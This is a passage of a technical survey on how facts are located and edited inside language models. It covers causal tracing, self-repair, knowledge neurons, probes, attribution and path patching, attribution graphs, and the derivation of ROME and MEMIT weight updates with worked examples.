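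*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studied single attention heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. It found self-repair in several model families, mostly in later layers, but the repair was incomplete and very noisy. For the same head, later components could make up for almost none of the lost effect on one token and more than all of it on another.

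Part of the repair came from rescaling rather than from a backup. Before a model produces its answer, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division enlarges what remains, including other contributions to the right answer. By a rough estimate, this makes up for about 30 percent of a head's direct effect. Another part came from a small number of neurons that had been counteracting the head and did so less after it was removed. Rushing and Nanda thought a single clean explanation was unlikely.

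Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that later components already work against a signal in the undamaged model, and that removing the signal merely releases this opposition. They asked four models whether factual statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried 53 to 57 percent of the verdict. They then gradually changed the signal in these neurons from its normal value to its value for the opposite verdict. The contributions of later components changed roughly in a straight line, whereas those of emergency backups should have stayed flat for a while and then jumped. Of 81 later neurons and weight directions that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those worked against the signal.

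The straight lines also predicted intermediate doses that the researchers had left out of the fit, with a median error of 9 percent of each component's range. This is good evidence against a switch, at least on this task. But the researchers tested only one kind of question, read the answer at one token, and chose the later components because they promote or suppress words related to truth or falsity.

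Two other studies from 2026 suggest the question is still open. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) returned to the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small. The right name initially led the wrong one by 2.57. Removing the three main heads that copy the right name reduced that lead by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing all eleven did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant, but Ahmad and colleagues tested ten heads in the same circuit and found that seven followed the straight line, all of them as standing opposition.

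*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both kinds of response in Pythia-410M. As ten heads were removed one at a time, other heads that had been suppressing the answer almost stopped suppressing it, and the net contribution of backup heads rose. Cutting only the removed heads' direct input to the backup heads did not produce this rise, so the trigger reaches them indirectly. Reduced suppression seems likely to explain much of self-repair, but less likely to explain all of it.

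A small removal score is weak evidence that the model doesn't need a component. Restoration can also miss backup components, because a trace copies activations from an undamaged run, and a backup that contributes nothing in that run leaves nothing to restore. Gong and colleagues prove that measuring components one at a time in the intact model can fail to separate a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. They instead remove the main components first, then look for others whose importance has grown. This method ranked the known backups far above most other heads, scoring 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method using only the intact model and 0.5 for chance. However, the researcher must already know the main components.

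### A trace belongs to a prompt

Heimersheim and Nanda caution that patching results hold only for the prompts used. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, a paper demonstrating a graphical tool for tracing and editing, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) found that even rewording a fact can change the layer where the trace peaks. They chose wordings that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, ran a causal trace on each, and recorded the peak layer.

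| Wording | Peak layer |
| --- | --- |
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | 16 |
| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | 12 |
| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | 20 |
| "The Space Needle is located in downtown" | 18 |
| "You can find the Space Needle in downtown" | 14 |
| "In the downtown district you will spot the iconic Space Needle of" | 14 |

The first and third wordings are the most telling. Since both begin "The Eiffel Tower" and later words can't affect earlier tokens, every clean activation on the name is identical in the two prompts, and so is everything the MLPs look up there. If the difference between layers 16 and 20 is real, it comes from how the rest of the prompt uses the information, and a different storage location can't explain it. (It could also be chance, since the noise in a trace is random.)

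This small demonstration covers two facts in three wordings each, plus an uncounted number of "further facts and rephrasings" with similar results, and Benz and colleagues say that firm conclusions would need a deeper study. They also report only the top layer for each wording. Neighboring layers hold much of the same information, so a curve can be nearly flat around its peak, in which case a small change moves the peak by several layers. The prompts also may not all test the same thing. In both wordings that end in "downtown", "Seattle" was among the model's ten leading candidates by layer 2 or 3. The researchers attribute this to a simple association between the two words, because it disappeared in the last wording.

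Still, the variation fits what others have seen across facts. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J and found peaks scattered over much of the model. An average heat map shows little of this scatter. Suppose three facts have peaks at layers 12, 16 and 20, and that each has an effect of 0.6 at its peak, falling by 0.1 with every layer on either side until it reaches zero. At layer 16 the average is (0.2 + 0.6 + 0.2) / 3, or about 0.33. At layers 12 and 20 it is about 0.27. The average is a broad hump with its top at layer 16, although two of the three facts peak elsewhere and each fact's own peak is nearly twice as high.

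Restoring ten layers at a time smooths the results further. The narrow confidence intervals that Meng and colleagues drew around their averages show how precisely they estimated the mean from 1,000 facts, but individual facts can still vary a great deal around it.

Averaging across texts hides part of the effect of restoration. At the highest point of their averaged MLP map, restoration brought the probability of the right answer to 15.0 percent. Choosing the best window for each text separately raised the average probability to 23.6 percent, close to the undamaged model's 27.0 percent. Some of the gap between 15.0 and 23.6 percent is a selection effect, because the best of many noisy measurements is biased upward. The rest arises because many facts have a strong peak somewhere other than where the averaged map peaks.

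### What survives

The best-supported finding is that the last token of the subject's name stands out on average, in models as different as GPT-2 XL and Mamba, though there are exceptions such as "Windows Media Player". Hase and colleagues are skeptical of using traces to choose a layer, but they accept this result and add that ROME works better on average at this token than at others. They note that a fact-by-fact comparison would be stronger evidence.

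It is less certain which kind of module matters. The evidence for MLPs is good in GPT-2 XL but weaker in the Qwen models, where early attention also matters, so a trace of one model is a poor guide to the important modules in another model family.

The evidence on depth supports a region of layers rather than a single layer. Benz and colleagues list six peaks, all between layers 12 and 20 of GPT-2 XL's 48, and remark that their results tended to converge on a similar part of the model. That range is not a firm boundary, since a trace of "Elon Musk was born in" with the same tool gave layer 7.

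In GPT-2 XL, a trace gives an editor a token, a probable type of module and a range of perhaps ten layers, each with its own MLP output matrix. ROME has to change exactly one of those matrices. Joshi and colleagues count knowledge editing among the tasks that require identifying individual elements, whereas identifying a group of them can be enough for steering a model's general behavior. The trace does not narrow the ten matrices to one, and whether a successful edit could do so afterward is a separate question.

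## Other ways to trace a fact

Causal tracing is one of several methods for following a fact through a model. Some of the others need far less compute, and some identify something smaller than a layer, such as a single neuron or the connection between two components.

| Method | What it points to | Cost | When to prefer it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention knockout | The layers where information passes from one token to another | One run per pair of positions and group of layers | To find the order of the steps in recall |
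| Probe | The tokens and layers where a classifier can read off an attribute | One run per example, plus training the classifier | To find when an attribute appears, whether or not the model uses it |
| Knowledge neurons | Single MLP neurons | About 13 seconds per fact in BERT | To get a short list of neurons to switch off or amplify |
| Attribution patching | Any state or component, approximately | Two forward passes and one backward pass | For a first scan of a large model |
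| Path patching | The connection between two components | At least one run per pair | To test a specific explanation |
| Attribution graph | Learned features and the links between them | Training a second network, then one graph per prompt | To explore a prompt with no explanation in mind yet |

### Three steps of recall

Geva and colleagues described the lookup and extraction stages in a 2023 study of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J that relied heavily on attention knockouts. When a token collects information from earlier tokens, attention gives each of them a score, and a softmax function turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. A knockout replaces a score with minus infinity, which makes its weight zero, so no information passes between those two tokens in that layer. Geva and colleagues blocked the prompt's last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens, in a group of neighboring layers at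 a time, and measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell.

Blocking the subject's tokens lowered it by up to about 60 percent, with the largest drop in the middle and upper layers. Blocking the other tokens, which mostly express the relation, lowered it by roughly 35 to 45 percent, and here the critical layers came earlier. The last token therefore collects the relation before it collects the subject's attribute. Together with experiments on what the subject's state contains, this led to an account in three steps:

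1. Early MLPs enrich the state at the last subject token with many attributes of the subject. Canceling the outputs of early MLPs cut the share of subject-related words among the state's top 50 by almost 90 percent, while canceling attention outputs cut it by less than 30 percent.
2. Attention carries information about the relation to the last token of the prompt.
3. In the upper layers, attention at the last token uses this information to pick the matching attribute out of the enriched subject state and copy it over.

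*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes the end of the process in much the same way, with an attention head moving the retrieved information to the last token.

The account explains why a causal trace shows two sites. Restoring the subject's state in the middle layers works because attention has not yet read it. Once attention has moved the attribute to the last token, only restoring the last token's state works.

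Geva and colleagues found that the attention heads that extract attributes in the third step often encode mappings from subjects to attributes in their weights. Part of a fact may therefore be stored in attention weights, which ROME and MEMIT don't change because they edit only MLPs.

A knockout is a removal test, so later layers can compensate for the blocked connection and make it look less important than it was. It also blocks only the direct connection, so information about the Space Needle could still reach the last token through "city" if attention had already copied it there.

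### Probes, and an attempt to read the lookup

A probe is a small classifier that predicts an attribute from a hidden state. To find where a model represents an athlete's sport, a researcher runs it on many athletes' names, saves the state h at the last subject token after layer l, and fits

$$\hat{y} = \text{softmax}(W h^{(l)} + b)$$

on some of the athletes. The probe's accuracy on the others, plotted by layer, shows where the sport becomes readable. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes an even simpler version, which averages the activations from many contexts that involve a concept and treats the result as the concept's direction. One run per athlete provides the states for every layer, so probing costs little.

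A probe doesn't intervene on the model, so high accuracy doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds. The probe may also learn the task itself. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, raise this doubt about a study that examined the neurons of a probe trained on BERT's output instead of BERT's own neurons. A state in GPT-2 XL has 1,600 entries, enough for a linear probe to fit almost any labels for 1,600 athletes, so accuracy should be measured only on athletes left out of the probe's training. Even then, a first name often suggests a country, so a fair comparison needs a second probe trained only on the name's token embeddings.

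In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) studied about 1,500 basketball, baseball and football players whose sport Pythia-2.8b could correctly recall. They found that most of the work of looking up the sport happened in the MLPs of layers 2 to 6, at the last token of the player's name. After those layers, a linear probe could read off the sport. Starting from this result, they tried to explain the lookup neuron by neuron.

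Many neurons across several layers contributed to turning a name into a sport, and the researchers found no readable account of how the layers combined their contributions. The results did not cleanly fit a simpler explanation, in which individual neurons fire for "Michael" followed by "Jordan", but not for other Michaels or other Jordans, and then add "basketball". The researchers suggested that looking up unrelated facts may involve no meaningful intermediate steps, because a model can't work out which sport Michael Jordan played from facts about other athletes. If so, one can identify the layers that turn a name into a sport, but may have to treat what happens between them as a lookup table.

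### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, had earlier reported that a handful of neurons express a given fact. A neuron here is one key-value pair of an MLP, and its activation is the single number that measures how strongly the key responds. They studied BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in a blank using the words on both sides of it, and examined its neurons at the blank. For a prompt x such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", the score of neuron i in layer l is

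$$\text{Attr}(w_i^{(l)}) = \bar{w}_i^{(l)} \int_{0}^{1} \frac{\partial P_x(\alpha\, \bar{w}_i^{(l)})}{\partial w_i^{(l)}}\, d\alpha$$

Here w is the neuron's activation, not a weight, and the bar marks its normal value. P is the probability of "Dublin" when the neuron has the value in brackets. The formula is a form of integrated gradients. It adds up the rate at which the probability changes as the activation rises from zero to normal.

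Because the score adds up a rate of change, as written it equals the probability with the neuron at its normal value minus the probability with the neuron switched off. It is therefore a removal score and can miss a neuron if others can take over its role. Switching off each of BERT's 36,864 neurons separately would take that many runs per prompt. Dai and colleagues instead used gradients computed in 20 steps, which took 13.3 seconds on average for a fact with nine prompts.

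They went on as follows:

1. Write several differently worded prompts for the fact.
2. For each prompt, keep the neurons that score more than a fifth of the highest score.
3. Keep only neurons that most of the prompts share, on the assumption that neurons for grammar or particular words will differ from prompt to prompt.

The method identified an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. This is weak evidence of how concentrated facts are, because the researchers started the last step's threshold at 70 percent of the prompts and adjusted it until the average fell between two and five.

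The selected neurons affect the answer. On average, setting their activations to zero lowered the answer's probability by 29 percent, leaving most of it intact, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 percent. The same changes to neurons chosen only for high activation shifted the probability by less than 2 percent either way.

Some of these neurons seem to be tied more to the relation than to the particular fact. Pairs of facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for pairs with different relations. The neurons for (Ireland, capital, Dublin) responded most strongly to sentences that call Dublin the capital, and hardly at all to one that calls it Ireland's most iconic destination. Changing a neuron tied to the relation may well change the model's answers about other countries' capitals.

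Dai and colleagues found most knowledge neurons in BERT's top layers, whereas Meng and colleagues placed facts in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL. Both findings could be true, although Niu and colleagues call them contradictory. Dai and colleagues looked only at the position where the model produces the answer, so they could not have found anything at the subject's name.

Niu and colleagues object, more convincingly, that the method also finds neurons for grammar. They applied it to sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", in which "those" must agree with a plural noun. In BERT, one neuron scored high for both "this" and "that", another for both "these" and "those", and switching them off shifted the probabilities of such words. They also found that changing neurons' activations seldom changed which word the model ranked first, and that the neurons often followed superficial cues such as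 which words occur together. They conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

The grammar result shows that a short list of high-scoring neurons is not unique to facts, so the list alone can't support the claim that a model stores facts in a few neurons. The neurons for Dublin may still have something to do with Ireland.

The third step of the selection keeps only the neurons that most wordings of a fact share, which hides variation between wordings. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Localization*, found that for many facts, different wordings lead to different neurons. They propose that neurons are tied to a query rather than to a fact, a view they call query localization, and that attention helps determine which neurons a query activates. Causal traces of the Eiffel Tower fact similarly peaked at different layers for different wordings. In both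 cases, an edit based on one wording may not change the model's answer to another.

*One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) measures the variation as uncertainty and selects neurons whose scores stay high across wordings and languages. It also questions using zero as the starting point, because the formula multiplies by the neuron's normal activation. A neuron that is normally near zero therefore scores near zero, even if its inactivity is informative. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) points out missing controls in neuron readings more generally. Studies that use prompt templates rarely include the target word in a different role, and they don't measure what a neuron does on ordinary text.

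### Estimating a trace from gradients

Attribution patching applies a similar idea to causal tracing, with one gradient in place of many. Let m be the metric, such as the logit difference, and let an asterisk mark values from the corrupted run. The estimated effect of restoring a state h is

$$\text{IE}(h) \approx (h_{\text{clean}} - h_*) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial h}\right|_{*}$$

The experimenter runs the clean prompt and saves its states, runs the corrupted prompt, and then computes the gradient of the metric by a single backward pass through the corrupted run. Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up gives the estimate. One backward pass provides the gradient for every state, so three passes replace the 480 restored runs of a ten-token trace in GPT-2 XL. The saving grows with smaller units, because the same three passes also score every neuron. (Some editing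 methods use gradient scores to choose the layer they edit.)

Attribution patching assumes that the metric keeps changing at its initial rate from the corrupted state to the clean one. This assumption can fail badly when the metric is probability. Suppose corruption leaves "Seattle" at a probability of 0.001, and restoring a state raises its log-odds by 6.75, which brings the probability to 0.46. At 0.001, each unit of log-odds adds only about 0.001 to the probability, so attribution patching predicts a gain of 0.007, while the true gain is about 0.46. Using logit difference as the metric removes this error, but others remain. For example, attention weights close to 0 or 1 barely respond to small changes, so the gradient can miss a head whose attention would shift to a different token under full restoration.

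These errors can hide an important component or exaggerate the effect of an unimportant one. A sensible procedure is to scan with attribution patching, then run exact restorations on the highest-scoring components and on a few low-scoring ones to check whether the scan missed anything.

### Following one connection

Path patching, which lets a restored output reach only one chosen later component, is simple to compute when both components are MLPs at the same token, because the residual stream is a sum. Let s be the output of the earlier one, the sender, and x the stream that enters the later one, the receiver. The experimenter gives the receiver

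$$\tilde{x} = x_* + (s_{\text{clean}} - s_*)$$

and leaves everything between them at its corrupted value. The receiver's new output then goes into the corrupted run, the later layers continue normally, and any rise in the right answer's probability must have come through that one connection.

In the model imagined earlier, layer 5 links the Space Needle to Seattle and layer 17 amplifies whatever city is present. An ordinary trace shows an effect at both layers. Path patching would show that layer 5 acts largely through layer 17, and that clean outputs from other layers have little effect on layer 17 unless layer 5's is included. These results would be evidence that layer 5 is the source of the fact.

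Path patching is best for checking a route that a trace or knockout has already suggested, because a model has so many connections between pairs of parts. GPT-2 XL has 96 attention and MLP parts, which makes 4,560 possible connections at a single token, before counting those between tokens.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph maps the connections behind one prediction all at once. It usually describes them using learned features rather than neurons, because many researchers have considered neurons poor units of analysis. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, since many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes neurons this way.

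To obtain features, researchers train a transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's MLPs. It receives an MLP's input and reproduces the output using a very large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can write to its own layer and all later ones. The graph for a prompt contains the tokens, the active features, the candidate answers, and error nodes for the parts of the MLP outputs that the transcoder fails to reproduce. The weight of each link is the direct contribution of one node to another. Adding up the weights of all the paths from a feature to the answer gives that feature's influence.

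A graph can contain many features, none of them labeled. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) use a knowledge edit to find the features that matter for a fact. They edit the fact, rebuild the graph, and look for features that have changed.

### Circuit-Diff

Friedman and Song worked with Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model, and a published cross-layer transcoder with 426,000 features. Their main example moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome:

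1. MEMIT edits the fact by changing the MLPs in layers 3 to 10, a band the researchers had chosen with the help of a causal trace.
2. The same transcoder produces a graph for the original model and one for the edited model, using the same prompt.
3. Each feature at each token gets a score for how its activation changed, from −1 if it disappeared to +1 if it newly appeared.
4. Prompts about other subjects, whose answers should stay the same, show how much activations move anyway. A feature passes only if it moved more than 99 percent of the features did there.
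5. The remaining features are ranked by the size of this score times the change in their influence on the answer.

The fourth step was essential. Across 500 CounterFact edits, the filter reduced the share of features counted as new in the edited model's graph from 94.4 to 14.0 percent. The share of the original graph's features counted as disappeared fell from 27.2 to 3.2 percent.

Friedman and Song tested whether the selected features affect the answer by changing them in the unedited model. For 24 edits, they changed the top 5 percent of features all at once, using the appeared features to promote the new answer and the disappeared features to suppress the old one. For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of features chosen only for their influence. The numbers are changes in the answer's logit, relative to the average over all tokens.

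| Features changed together | Chosen by Circuit-Diff | Chosen by influence alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Promoting the new answer, no filter | +9.98 | +5.90 |
| Promoting the new answer, with filter | +8.16 | +4.94 |
| Suppressing the old answer, no filter | −42.4 | −41.3 |
| Suppressing the old answer, with filter | −24.8 | −35.3 |

Comparing graphs helped to find features that promote the new answer. It added almost nothing for suppressing the old answer, and with the filter it did worse there than influence alone. Changes of 25 to 42 logits are very large. The researchers tried activations up to eight times their usual size, with the sign reversed for suppression, and reported the result for each set at its most effective setting. The results show how far these features can push the answer, which may be much further than they do when the model runs normally.

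Many of the features are easy to interpret. Among those that disappeared, one responds to "Louvre Museum in Paris" and another to the events of 1789. Those that appeared include features for Julius Caesar and the legions, Romulus and Remus, and rival popes. But among the 15 strongest features that disappeared, one responds most to the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia and another to the mayor of Jerusalem, so part of what the edit removed seems to concern cities or institutions in general.

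The locations are harder to use. New features appeared in layers 7 to 10 at the last token of "Eiffel Tower", inside the band that MEMIT had rewritten. The edit put the new fact there, which doesn't show where the model kept the old one. One such feature appeared in 12 of 25 edits on unrelated subjects, and Friedman and Song suspect that it tracks the act of editing. The features that disappeared were mostly at the prompt's last token in layers 15 to 25, with some at the words "in the". The model reads out its answer at those places, so these features point to the extraction stage and not to the weights that first linked the tower to Paris.

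The transcoder also works worst on prompts that ask for the edited fact, which matter most for the comparison, because it learned to imitate the MLPs before the edit. In 20 single edits, the replacement score, which measures how much of the graph's paths from the prompt to the answer runs through features rather than error nodes, fell by a median of about 0.3 on these prompts. A more lenient score of how completely the graph explains its nodes fell by only about 0.06. Neither score changed much on prompts about other subjects. Training the transcoder further on the edited model recovered very little, because one edit leaves the rest of the model nearly intact and the training stopped almost at once.

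Circuit-Diff is therefore better for inspecting what an edit changed than for deciding where to make one. It runs on a single graphics card with 48 GB of memory, but it needs a transcoder already trained for the model.

### Does a neuron have one job?

Transcoders would be less necessary if neurons were readable. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026 by Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that they mostly are. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two poles. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of poles had one main function, 7 percent had two related ones, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. For GPT-2 XL, the model used in much of the work on tracing, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a figure of about 70 percent in a random sample of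 500 neurons. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI had interpreted 1.7 percent.

thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against reading the rise from 1.7 to 90 percent as a like-for-like improvement. The result depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations one includes, as Cammarata acknowledges. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

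This objection applies less to experiments on what neurons do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the expert layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. Strong activations, which are the easiest to describe, therefore account for most of what these neurons contribute to the model's performance. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues still found that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

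In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellows program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examine both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and the writer of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

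They read these additions with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which translates a vector in the middle of the model into words by averaging, over many token positions, how changes at that layer affect the output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions contribute very noisy gradients that corrupt the average, so the 1 percent figure may change with a better lens. But it would have to be much higher for neurons to look like arbitrary mixtures again.

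If these findings hold, tracing through neurons becomes more attractive. The contributions of an MLP's neurons add up to its output exactly (apart from a constant), so the trace has no error nodes and doesn't rely on a transcoder that an edit could make outdated. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) find that describing a computation takes no more neurons than it takes features of a sparse autoencoder, a close relative of the transcoder. They also built a gradient-based method for tracing circuits through neurons. After an edit to an MLP's second matrix, a researcher would still need to interpret the neurons again, because the edit changes the vectors they add.

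Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so their work doesn't bring back the idea that a fact is stored in four neurons. The neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, which suggests that a neuron can have a single role even when a fact depends on many neurons. This fits the athlete study's failure to find a compact lookup, but it gives more hope of interpreting the individual parts.

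Suppose a model is completing a sentence about where the Space Needle is, "Seattle" leads the next candidate by 2 logits, and 40 neurons each add 0.1 to that lead. Switching off any one of them leaves a lead of 1.9, and changing the answer requires switching off more than 20. One neuron might respond to the Pacific Northwest and another to world's fairs, and each would also contribute to facts about other places. An edit that changes only the Space Needle's location has to depend on the particular combination of neurons that the name "Space Needle" activates.

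## Turning a trace into a weight change

A causal trace suggests where to edit a model, but it doesn't give the new weights. The output matrix of a single MLP in GPT-2 XL has 1,600 rows and 6,400 columns, or about ten million weights. ROME computes their new values with a least-squares formula, and most later locate-then-edit methods use a variant of it.

### The output matrix as a memory

Meng and colleagues treat an MLP's second matrix, W, as a linear associative memory, an idea from the early 1970s. The key k is the vector of the MLP's neuron activations, and the output Wk is the value stored for it. If the keys are the columns of a matrix K and the values are the columns of V, then

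$$WK \approx V$$

The match is only approximate because a model processes far more keys than the matrix has columns. A matrix with 6,400 columns can fit 6,400 independent keys exactly, but beyond that the best it can do is minimize the total squared error. Because all the stored pairs share the same weights, writing a new pair (k\*, v\*) disturbs the others, and ROME looks for the change that disturbs them least.

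### Deriving the update

ROME requires the new matrix Ŵ to satisfy Ŵk\* = v\* exactly and, among all matrices that do, picks the one that minimizes ‖ŴK − V‖². The derivation takes four steps:

1. Assume that the old matrix W already minimizes the squared error. Setting the derivative to zero gives WKKᵀ = VKᵀ.
2. Add the new requirement with a Lagrange multiplier Λ, a vector with one entry per row of W. The condition for the new matrix becomes ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ.
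3. Subtract the first condition from the second. The term with V cancels, and writing C for KKᵀ leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ.
4. Multiply by the inverse of C, then choose Λ so that Ŵk\* = v\*.

The result is

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

The change is a column vector times a row vector, so it is a matrix of rank one, which gives the method its name. Every row is a multiple of the same vector, C⁻¹k\*.

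The cancellation in step 3 makes the method practical, because nobody has a list of the keys and values that a model stored during training. The values don't appear in the final formula, which depends on the keys only through C, a record of how often and how strongly keys point in each direction. Meng and colleagues estimate C from 100,000 keys, which they collect by running Wikipedia articles through the model and saving the key at every token, whether or not the token is part of a subject's name.

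Step 1 looks like a strong assumption, since training never solved this least-squares problem. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) avoids it and instead aims to keep the matrix's current outputs on the old keys. W fits those outputs perfectly by definition, and the formula stays the same. The formula therefore protects the layer's current behavior on typical text and makes no reference to facts.

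### A two-dimensional example

In a small example, a memory has two-dimensional keys and values, and its matrix W is the identity, so it returns every key unchanged. The old keys are (1, 0), which occurs four times, and (0, 1), which occurs once. Summing the outer product of each key with itself over all five occurrences gives C = diag(4, 1). The edit should make the key k\* = (1, 1) return v\* = (3, 1).

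At present W returns (1, 1) for this key, so the missing part is v\* − Wk\* = (2, 0). Next, C⁻¹k\* = (0.25, 1), and its product with k\* is 1.25. Dividing (2, 0) by 1.25 gives Λ = (1.6, 0), and the new matrix is

$$\hat{W} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} 1.6 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} 0.25 & 1 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 1.4 & 1.6 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

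For k\* it returns (1.4 + 1.6, 1) = (3, 1), as required. The common key (1, 0) now returns (1.4, 0), an error of 0.4, and the rare key (0, 1) returns (1.6, 1), an error of 1.6. With the common key counted four times, the total squared error is 4 × 0.16 + 2.56 = 3.2. An update computed without C would have split the change evenly between the two directions, giving an error of 1 on each key and a total squared error of 4 × 1 + 1 = 5.

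The same algebra shows how far the edit moves the output for any other key k:

$$\hat{W}k - Wk = (v_* - Wk_*)\;\frac{k_*^{T}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{T}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The edit shifts the output for each key by some fraction of the full change. In the example, the fraction is 0.2 for (1, 0), 0.8 for (0, 1) and zero for (4, −1), so the new matrix still returns (4, −1) for that key. The fraction measures how similar k is to the edited key, with common directions counting for less. If the key for the Turkish Historical Society resembles the key for Gazi University, an edit that places the university in Glasgow also shifts the output for the society part of the way towards Glasgow.

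### Computing the key and the value

The key has to be the vector that the model will produce when it next reads the subject's name. Meng and colleagues run the name through the model once after each of twenty random prefixes, half of them five tokens long and half ten, and average the activations at the name's last token. Without any prefix, the overall CounterFact score fell from 89.2 to 86.1. Using more or longer prefixes hardly helped.

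The value comes from gradient descent. The weights stay frozen while an optimizer adjusts a vector z, which replaces the MLP's output at the subject's last token, until the model gives the desired answer. The loss to be minimized is, roughly,

$$\underbrace{-\log \mathbb{P}\,[\text{new answer} \mid \text{prompt}]}_{\text{averaged over random prefixes}} \;+\; \underbrace{D_{\text{KL}}}_{\text{drift on "subject is a"}}$$

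The second term penalizes changes to what the model predicts after "Gazi University is a", so that the model still treats Gazi University as a university. The search takes at most 20 steps, and its result is v\*. ROME changes no weights until the search is done. It then changes weights at layer 18 in GPT-2 XL, which Meng and colleagues chose as the center of the MLPs' causal effect.

The second term matters because the key does not encode the relation. The MLP retrieves the same v\* whatever is asked about the subject, so an edit to one attribute replaces the value that the layer contributes to all of them. A single short prompt protects the other attributes only loosely. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL wrote that Microsoft had long used the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. Meng and colleagues call this essence drift. Changes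 to other attributes can also be desirable. When they edited the model to place Liberty Island in Scotland, it put Loch Lomond next to the island, although no prompt in the edit mentioned lakes.

### ROME against fine-tuning

ROME was the only method that did well on both generalization and specificity when tested on 7,500 CounterFact records, with one edit at a time to GPT-2 XL.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Score |
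| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning with capped weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 35.6 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

MEND trains a second network to turn the gradient for a new fact into a weight change. The knowledge-neuron method adds scaled word embeddings to the parts of the output matrix that belong to its selected neurons. This method locates a fact far more narrowly than ROME does, but that evidently doesn't make up for the cruder value it writes, since its efficacy is barely above that of the unedited model.

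Fifteen volunteers also compared generated text for 50 edits. They were 1.8 times as likely to choose ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact as they were to choose text from capped fine-tuning. But they found ROME's text somewhat less fluent, a loss that did not show up in the automatic score.

The trace explains at most part of the difference. Meng and colleagues searched for the best layer for fine-tuning and used layer 1 for the plain version and layer 0 for the capped one, while ROME used layer 18. The methods also differ in how they compute the change and in whether they use C. Isolating the trace's contribution requires running ROME itself at different layers and tokens. Meng and colleagues did this too, and found that edits generalized best at the last subject token in the middle layers.

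### MEMIT: thousands of facts at once

ROME edits one fact, and repeating it soon fails. On GPT-J it performed well up to 10 successive edits and was already getting worse at 32. MEMIT instead solves for all the edits together. With u new facts, the new keys form a matrix K₁ with u columns and the new values a matrix M₁. Meng and colleagues drop the exact requirement and minimize the squared error over old and new pairs jointly. The old matrix W₀ again satisfies W₀K₀K₀ᵀ = M₀K₀ᵀ, and subtracting this from the condition for the combined problem gives

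$$\Delta = R\,K_1^{T}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{T})^{-1}, \qquad R = M_1 - W_0K_1$$

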